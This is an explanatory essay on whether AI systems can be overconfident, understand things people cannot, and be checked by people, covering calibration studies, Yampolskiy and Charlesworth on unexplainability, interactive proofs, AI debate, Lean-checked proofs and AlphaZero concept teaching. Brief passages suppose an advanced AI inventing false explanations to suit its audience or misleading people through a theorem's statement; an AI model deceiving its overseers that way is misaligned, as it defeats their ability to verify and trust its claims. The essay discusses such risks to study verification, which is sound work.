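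A model that calculates how probable each input is, and treats improbable inputs as unfamiliar, can fail to recognize unfamiliar ones. In 2018 Eric Nalisnick and colleagues trained models on small photographs of animals and vehicles, then tested them on pictures of house numbers. The models gave the house numbers higher probabilities than the kinds of picture they had learned from.

For example, if a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most probable sequence of 1,000 tosses is 1,000 heads, but anyone who saw that would suspect that something had changed. Checking whether the share of heads is close to 60% works better than checking how probable the sequence is. That check would flag 1,000 heads but could miss 600 heads followed by 400 tails. Someone has to choose which features to check, and a new kind of situation may differ in a feature that nobody chose.

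Sometimes there is nothing unusual to detect. Each flight of the de Havilland Comet looked like the ones before it until the cabin failed. A computer that monitored the same instruments as the crew would have had no more warning than they did.

### Are people any better?

People are often overconfident too. In a 1977 study, Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein asked people to choose between two answers to a question and give the odds that they were right. When people gave odds of 100 to 1, they were right only about 73% of the time, when they should have been right 99% of the time. Weather forecasters are much better at judging the odds of rain, probably because they make similar forecasts every day and soon find out whether they were right.

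People also claim to know about things that don't exist. Stav Atir, Emily Rosenzweig and David Dunning reported in 2015 that people who considered themselves knowledgeable about personal finance were more likely to claim familiarity with invented terms such as "pre-rated stocks". Warning them that some terms were made up did not remove the effect.

The early results for language models look worse. In early 2025, the first models tested on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, got fewer than one in ten right, and their stated confidence was typically more than 70 percentage points too high. But the exam includes only questions that leading models had already got wrong, which makes any model look overconfident.

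The human studies have a similar problem. In 1991 Gerd Gigerenzer, Ulrich Hoffrage and Heinz Kleinbölting asked people which of two German cities was larger. When they chose the cities at random, instead of selecting questions as earlier researchers had, most of the overconfidence disappeared.

Comparing a model's hallucination rate with a person's confidence is also unfair for other reasons. The people in the 1977 study could express doubt by giving lower odds, while Artificial Analysis counts a hesitant wrong answer as wrong. Its questions also cover more specialities than any one person knows. A lawyer who has never studied medicine can easily tell that she knows nothing about kidney disease. A language model was trained on text about both law and medicine, so the gaps in its knowledge are scattered and probably harder to notice. However, a model that answers from memory can't look things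 up or ask a colleague, as people usually can.

A fair test would give people and models the same randomly chosen questions, the same penalties for mistakes and the same chance to decline to answer. Without such a test, there is good evidence that both are overconfident, but not that current models are generally more overconfident than people.

### What better training could fix

Much of the models' overconfidence seems to come from training. Kirichenko and colleagues tested one family of models at successive stages of post-training and found that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards made them less likely to decline to answer when they should. Adding instructions that described when not to answer helped considerably. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models internally represent whether a problem can be solved, but their answers often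 leave this out.

Kirichenko and colleagues are more pessimistic and think instructions cannot fix what they call a "fundamental inability to reason about uncertainty". The recent results make this less convincing. Gemini 4 Carbon's low share of wrong answers suggests that a model can learn to decline many of the questions it would get wrong, at least for questions about familiar kinds of facts.

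Better training cannot supply a fact that is missing from the data and can't be inferred from them. Nobody, however intelligent, could work out Kalai's birthday from other people's birthdays. A person or machine without the necessary information can avoid a false answer only by declining to answer or finding out more. Every learner, including Holloway's human beings, also faces the problem that no finite set of observations can guarantee that the next situation will resemble the earlier ones.

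AI systems do have one practical disadvantage. When an engineer overlooks a danger, a colleague with different experience may notice it. A thousand copies of the same model are likely to overlook the same things, because they have all had the same training.

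## Could an AI understand what people cannot, and could they tell?

An AI system that overlooks some things may still understand other things better than any person does. It might handle more at once, as a chess program does when it compares millions of positions before it moves. Or it might have kinds of concepts that people lack, and detect something in a single position that no person would think to look for.

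A chess program could find the same winning move by understanding something people don't or by comparing millions of positions, so results alone don't show which it did. One test is to stop the program from searching ahead. In 2024 Anian Ruoss and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a network to choose moves without searching through continuations, and it reached a grandmaster's rating in fast online games against people. Its strength can't have come from comparing millions of positions. But the network still makes hundreds of millions of calculations for each move, and these may include some looking ahead that nobody programmed.

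It is more revealing to find out what people can learn from the machine.

| What people can do | What probably gave the AI its advantage |
|---|---|
| Follow its reasoning once they have more time, notes and helpers | Handling more at once |
| Learn an idea from its examples and then solve new cases alone | A concept that people lacked but could form |
| Check every step, but never use the idea themselves, even after long teaching | Perhaps a concept that people cannot form |

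If people could not understand an AI's idea, they might not know why. It might require a concept they were unable to form, but an idea with a thousand parts that all affect each other could be just as impossible for them to understand.

### Accurate or understandable

The computer scientist Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that people will never understand some decisions of very advanced AI. He leaves out simple cases such as a program that plays noughts and crosses. His main argument runs roughly as follows:

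1. A fully accurate explanation of a decision includes everything that contributed to it.
2. In a large neural network, billions of numbers contribute to a decision.
3. Nobody can understand an explanation that lists them all, and a shorter one leaves something out.
4. So no explanation of such a decision is both fully accurate and understandable.

His example is a network that uses a hundred facts about a person to decide whether she gets a mortgage. If the bank tells her only about the two most important facts, it leaves out 98 others that also affected the result.

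The first premise is too strict. It asks for every contribution, which is like Descartes's demand that a person put her arms around the whole mountain. Suppose the applicant needed a score of 600 and got 580. "With £4,000 more income and everything else the same, you would have got the loan" may be exactly true, and the bank can check it by running the program again. The sentence mentions only one of the hundred facts, but it doesn't misstate the others. It doesn't explain why the network gives income so much weight, which she may also want to know.

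Yampolskiy supports the third premise with the counting argument about compression, which shows that most long strings have no shorter description. That doesn't establish that a particular network's decision has no shorter description. He replies that an AI that restricted itself to decisions it can explain briefly would sometimes have to pass over the best one. This is a real drawback if the best decisions are often complicated.

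In chess, he thinks the ideal explanation of a queen sacrifice would be a proof that it forces checkmate in, say, 12 moves. If the opponent had three possible replies each time, the proof would have to cover 3¹¹, or 177,147, lines of play. No player could keep them all in mind, but one might see that the king can never leave its corner, and so understand why every line ends in checkmate.

He also argues that a human mind, which has finitely many possible states, can never fully understand a mind with many more. But a mileage counter with enough digits has more possible states than a brain, and anyone who knows how an ordinary counter works understands it. Another argument uses Gödel's theorem: if decisions correspond to mathematical statements and explanations to proofs, some correct decisions have no explanation, because some true statements have no proof. But if a statement has no proof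 in a formal system, a machine that relies on that system can't prove it either. And even if nobody can prove that a decision was right, it may still be possible to explain how the machine reached it.

Yampolskiy himself says that people will fail "in practice" to follow some explanations, though in theory they could follow them given infinite time. He compares the seven or so items people can hold in short-term memory with a machine that holds a trillion. This is a strong case for the first kind of advantage, handling more at once, but it is not evidence that there are concepts people cannot form.

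He also warns that an advanced AI could invent a false explanation to suit its audience. If he is right, people can't trust an explanation just because it is easy to understand, and they need some way to check whether it is true.

### Could people understand a copy of themselves?

Yampolskiy cites a theorem by Arthur Charlesworth, a computer scientist at the University of Richmond. In *Definitively Identifying an Inherent Limitation to Actual Cognition* (2019), Charlesworth presents a related theorem and uses it to ask whether people could ever fully comprehend how human minds turn questions into answers. He borrows a strict standard of understanding from the computer scientist Donald Knuth, who wrote that a person doesn't really understand something until she has taught it to a computer.

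The proof adapts Turing's argument about halting. Suppose a program gives exactly the answers that Ann would give.

1. We can use it to write another program, Q, which first works out how Ann would answer the question "Does Q ever halt?"
2. If she would answer yes, Q goes into an endless loop. If she would answer no, Q stops.
3. So either answer is wrong. If she would never answer, Q waits for ever, and she has missed the right answer, which was no.

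So either no program can reproduce Ann's answers, or one can, and there is a question about it that she cannot answer correctly. If no program can, perhaps because her decisions depend on truly random events in her brain, then nobody can fully understand her by Knuth's standard.

Gödel's either-or statement about minds and machines is similar to Charlesworth's theorem, but Gödel's argument assumes a reasoner who never contradicts herself. Charlesworth cites experiments in which people make many logical mistakes, and his theorem allows for such errors, even in a sum like 18 + 25.

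He also assumes that each question and answer fits into a finite string of symbols, that only Ann's first answer counts, and that nobody outside may help her. Like Church and Turing, he assumes that a program can carry out any step-by-step procedure. "Ann" can be any finite group of people together with their computers, so if a program exactly reproduced the answers of all humanity, humanity could not fully master it.

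The theorem is sound, but its conclusion depends heavily on what "fully" means. Ann fails on a question designed to make her fail, and Ben could answer it easily. Once she has said yes, she could even answer it herself, because she can then work out that Q never halts. She might understand every line of the program and still get the answer wrong. Knuth's standard is also strict about randomness. If atomic decay is truly random, no program can reproduce when atoms decay, but it seems odd to say that physicists therefore don't understand it.

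The theorem gives neither people nor AI an advantage, because an AI system would have the same trouble with a program that copied *its* answers. Charlesworth remarks that it might not be surprising if people could not understand an AI superior to them, but he doesn't claim to have proved this. A program may fail on one peculiar question about its own behaviour and still explain correctly why it refused a loan, so it doesn't follow that a system that can't comprehend itself can't explain itself, although Yampolskiy suggests it does.

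### Asking our successors

At the end of his essay, Wolpert asks how people could learn whether part of reality is beyond what they can conceive. He thinks they might find out by building a computer more powerful than any Turing machine, connecting devices to their brains, or learning to communicate with whales or extraterrestrials. He emphasizes successors that people design, either living things or AI systems. He expects these successors within 50 to 100 years, with much greater mental abilities than humans have, and proposes that people ask them.

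He expects the most capable AI to be a network of systems rather than a single one. His example uses smart contracts, which are agreements written as programs that run automatically on a shared public record. Suppose two AI systems, A and B, are about to make such a contract, and a third, C, sees it. C can demand money from A by threatening to *pay* A later, in an amount that depends on what A does under the contract. The promised payment would change A's incentives, B would adjust its behaviour, and A could end up worse off than if it had met C's demand.

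Smart contracts can contain any program, so no general method can predict what a network of them will do. Wolpert concludes that such networks will soon pose problems that people cannot solve, "even in theory". He compares them with the flash crash of 2010, when simple trading programs helped wipe about 1,000 points off the Dow Jones index within minutes.

This argument moves too quickly from the lack of a general method to the claim that people couldn't understand the actual networks. The AI systems would have no general method either. On Ethereum, the best-known platform for smart contracts, every step of a program costs a fee, and the program stops when the money runs out, so it is certain to halt. Being hard to predict is also different from being intelligent. Nobody foresaw the flash crash, but the trading programs involved understood less about markets than their owners did.

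Asking our successors is a better idea, but we would have to judge their answer without understanding the facts in question. A language model would probably agree that some facts are inconceivable to humans, since many people have written this. Even a much more capable system could be mistaken or mislead us.

### The two balls

People could sometimes tell if an AI understood something they could not. Suppose Ben is colour-blind and has two balls that look the same to him. Ann tells him that one is red and the other green. He can test her claim without relying on her honesty.

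1. Ben shows Ann a ball in each hand, then puts both behind his back.
2. He tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them.
3. He shows them again and asks whether he swapped them.

If the balls really look the same, Ann can only guess, and she has a 1 in 2 chance of being right. Her chance of being right 20 times in a row is

(1/2)²⁰ = 1/1,048,576,

or about one in a million. So if she gets all 20 right, Ben has excellent evidence that she can see a difference.

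The test depends on Ben's precautions. Without the coin, Ann might learn to predict him, and a mirror behind him would invalidate the test. She might also recognise one ball by a scratch, so he can be more confident that the balls differ than that they differ in colour. He also doesn't learn what red looks like, however often she is right.

In 2018 Ryan Poplin and colleagues at Google reported that a neural network could tell from a photograph of the back of the eye whether it belonged to a man or a woman. Given one photograph of each, it could tell which was which about 97% of the time. Eye doctors knew of no such difference, but they could be sure that the photographs contained one because they knew whose eyes they were. Ben has the same advantage over Ann because he knows whether he swapped the balls.

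### Checking a sum too long to add up

In 1985 Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff, and independently László Babai, developed a general theory of such tests, called interactive proofs. A prover with unlimited computing power tries to convince a checker who has limited time but can ask random questions. A true claim should pass, and a false one should almost always fail no matter what the prover does.

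A small sum illustrates the main technique. The prover claims that the values of *x* + 3*y* + 2*xy* add up to 10 over all the ways of setting *x* and *y* to 0 or 1.

1. The checker asks for the sum over *y* only, with *x* left open. The prover answers 4*x* + 3. This is 3 when *x* = 0 and 7 when *x* = 1, which does add up to 10.
2. The checker picks a random number for *x*, say 5, so 4*x* + 3 is 23. She asks for the original formula with *x* = 5, and the prover answers 5 + 13*y*. Its values for *y* = 0 and *y* = 1 are 5 and 18, which add up to 23.
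3. She picks a random number for *y*, say 2, so 5 + 13*y* is 31. She then works out the original formula herself for *x* = 5 and *y* = 2 and also gets 31.

If the prover had claimed a total of 11, it would have needed a false formula in the first step, such as 5*x* + 3. The graphs of the true and false formulas are different straight lines, which cross at most once. If the checker chooses from a million numbers, her chance of picking the crossing point is at most one in a million. Otherwise the prover must defend another false total in the next step, and the checker catches it at the end when she does the calculation herself.

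With two variables, this takes more work than adding the four numbers directly. With 100 variables, there would be more than 10³⁰ numbers to add, but the checker would need only 100 rounds.

In 1990 Adi Shamir, building on work by several others, used this technique to prove that an interactive proof can settle any question that a computer could answer with a reasonable amount of *memory*, even if the computer would take longer than the age of the universe. "Reasonable" means that the memory grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. For example, a prover could convince a checker that one player can force a win from a certain position in the game Hex, on a board of any size, although the checker could never follow the whole strategy.

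Actual AI systems don't have unlimited computing power, though. A prover that had to add up 10³⁰ numbers would never finish the first round. The theorem also covers only questions with an exact mathematical form, which excludes whether a new drug is safe or whether there are facts people can't conceive. No exchange with a single prover can settle every question about whether a program halts.

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed a looser version for ordinary questions, in which two AI systems debate in front of a human judge. This would work well in Hex, where the judge could learn who had the winning position by watching a single game, if both systems played perfectly. In a debate about a drug, though, the better speaker could persuade the judge, and Yampolskiy is surprised that anyone would offer people as targets for competing explanations from AI systems.

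### Proofs that nobody can read through

Mathematicians already accept proofs that no one has read in full. The best-known is the proof of the four-colour theorem, which states that any flat map can be coloured with four colours so that neighbouring regions always differ. Two earlier proofs, published in 1879 and 1880, each contained a mistake that went unnoticed for more than a decade.

Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four colour theorem in 1976. They supposed that some maps need five colours and considered the smallest such map. They showed that it must contain at least one of nearly 2,000 arrangements of regions. For each arrangement, a computer checked that any map containing it could be reduced to a smaller map that also needs five colours. This contradicts the assumption that the original map was the smallest, so no map needs five colours. The computer took more than 1,000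 hours, and nobody could repeat all its work by hand.

The American philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979 that the computer-assisted proof of the four-colour theorem was not a proof in the traditional sense, because no mathematician could survey it, meaning look through the whole argument and see that it works. He imagined a brilliant Martian mathematician called Simon, whose results are so reliable that his colleagues begin to accept "Simon says" as a step in a proof. Tymoczko thought "the computer says" was the same kind of step. In his view, the evidence for the theorem was good, but it was experimental, like the evidence physicists use.

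One answer is that long proofs by people have the same weakness. A mathematician who reads 300 pages has to trust her memory of the first hundred. Even the 1879 proof, which was short enough for anyone to survey, was wrong. Thomas Hales's 1998 proof about the densest way to stack balls, a problem Kepler raised in 1611, combined long arguments with large computer calculations. After several years, the referees said they were 99% certain it was correct but couldn't check everything.

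Proof checkers give people a better way to tell whether a proof is correct. Georges Gonthier had checked the whole proof of the four-colour theorem in Coq by 2005, and Hales and his colleagues completed a similar check of the ball-stacking proof in 2014. The part of a checker that determines whether a step is valid can be a fairly small program, which people can read and test on thousands of other proofs. They then don't have to trust the much longer calculation, though they still have to trust the computer and make sure that the formal statement means what they think it means.

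AI systems that write proofs in Lean seem much more like Simon than the computer that Appel and Haken used in 1976. Appel and Haken designed their own method and knew why it should work, while an AI may find a method that no person has thought of. Simon's colleagues had to rely on his reputation, but Lean checks each step of an AI's proof just as it would check a person's. An AI could deliberately mislead people more easily through the statement of a theorem than through its proof.

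A long formal proof need not be hard to understand. The recent proof about unit distances runs to 1.2 million lines in Lean, which would take more than a year to read at ten seconds a line and eight hours a day. The ordinary version is short because mathematicians can leave out most of what Lean needs. But nobody has found a proof of the four-colour theorem short enough for a person to read through and check.

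### Four colours or six

Proving that six colours are enough for any flat map is much easier. A formula of Leonhard Euler's implies that every such map has a region with at most five neighbours. If we leave that region blank and colour the rest with six colours, its neighbours use at most five of them, so one is left for the blank region. If the rest is hard to colour, we can leave another region blank in the same way, and continue until so few regions are left that colouring them is easy.

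Someone who follows this argument understands why six colours are enough and can adapt it to other surfaces. On a doughnut-shaped planet, Euler's formula guarantees only that some region has at most six neighbours, so she can work out that seven colours are enough. Someone who trusts Gonthier's check knows that four colours are enough on a flat map, but the check gives her little idea why, or what would happen on another surface.

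A checked proof can give people knowledge without comprehension. Tymoczko would call this experimental knowledge, but few people would deny that it is knowledge. Similarly, most people know that smoking causes cancer because they trust those who have checked the evidence. But somebody understands that evidence, while a long proof by an AI may never be understood by anyone.

Comprehension also comes in degrees. Gonthier understands the plan of the four-colour proof very well, although he can't go through all the cases himself. If people couldn't recognise a plan in an AI's proof, they would still know that the theorem was true and could use it in other proofs, but they might not know which other problems the method would solve.

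### What the grandmasters learned

A proof checker can confirm that an AI's proof is correct, but it can't show whether people could learn to think as the AI does. Researchers have studied this question with AlphaZero, which learned chess only by playing itself. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) found in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* that its network had still come to represent many of the concepts human players use.

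Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked instead for concepts that it has and people don't. The network represents each position as a long list of numbers, *z*. The researchers treated a concept as another list, *v*, which gives a weight to each of those numbers. To find one, they compared the line of play that AlphaZero preferred with lines it considered worse, and looked for weights such that

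*v* · *z*(preferred line) ≥ *v* · *z*(worse line)

at every step, where the dot means multiplying matching numbers and adding up the results. Many lists of weights meet this condition, so they chose the one with the smallest total weight, which tends to leave most of the weights at zero.

Most of the candidate concepts were useless because they were already familiar or applied only to a single position. The researchers tested whether they could teach each concept to an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the right move in positions where the concept applied. They trained it on some examples and tested it on others. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates. They then kept only concepts that they could reconstruct more accurately from AlphaZero's games than from games between people, which removed 27.1% of the rest and left fewer than one in fifty of the original candidates.

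Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to learn 13 of the concepts. Each first solved puzzles based on three or four concepts, then studied AlphaZero's solutions, and finally solved new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were or which puzzles belonged together. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
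|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

In one puzzle, a grandmaster developed a bishop with a natural move. AlphaZero first moved the bishop two squares further, which tempted Black to push a pawn, and then brought it back to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn move weakened the protection around Black's king enough for White to give up the queen for a bishop and a knight several moves later. By the usual count, White gave up nine points of material for six, and would have been losing without the pawn move. The grandmasters called some of AlphaZero's ideas "something new" and "not natural".

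The evidence is encouraging but limited. The grandmasters did better on eight concepts, the same on three and worse on two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues report a standard error of 0.12 for this average, which looks too small. If each concept counts as one result, this spread of gains and losses implies a standard error of at least 0.3. The improvement would still be unlikely to come from chance alone, but the evidence for it is weaker than the paper suggests.

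The grandmasters may also have learned something more general, such as to look for strange moves in AlphaZero's puzzles. The researchers acknowledge this, though they think players this strong look for unusual moves anyway. When they taught the earlier version of AlphaZero, examples of the concept helped much more than random positions from AlphaZero's games. They made no such comparison with the grandmasters. They could have had some of the players study one concept and then solve puzzles about another.

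If the grandmasters learned the concepts, they learned them from examples, without a translation into words, much as children learn what a dog is before anyone defines the word. Schut and colleagues say that any description in ordinary words makes a new concept sound like old ones, and that their own descriptions probably miss part of it. Davidson tied alien concepts to languages that nobody could translate, but a person who can't translate a word may still be able to learn it.

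The new puzzles also help separate the two kinds of advantage. The grandmasters worked without a computer, and four puzzles per concept can't have made them much faster at calculating. So at least some of what they lacked was probably an idea rather than computing power. Schut and colleagues suggest that people learn which ideas belong in which positions and stop considering the others, while AlphaZero combines familiar ideas more freely.

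However, the study could not have found a concept that people cannot form. The researchers discarded every candidate they could not teach to another version of AlphaZero, and the ones they kept concern a game that people invented and have studied for centuries. The five concepts on which the grandmasters did not improve are not evidence of such a limit either, because the players had only a few examples of each and little time to study them.
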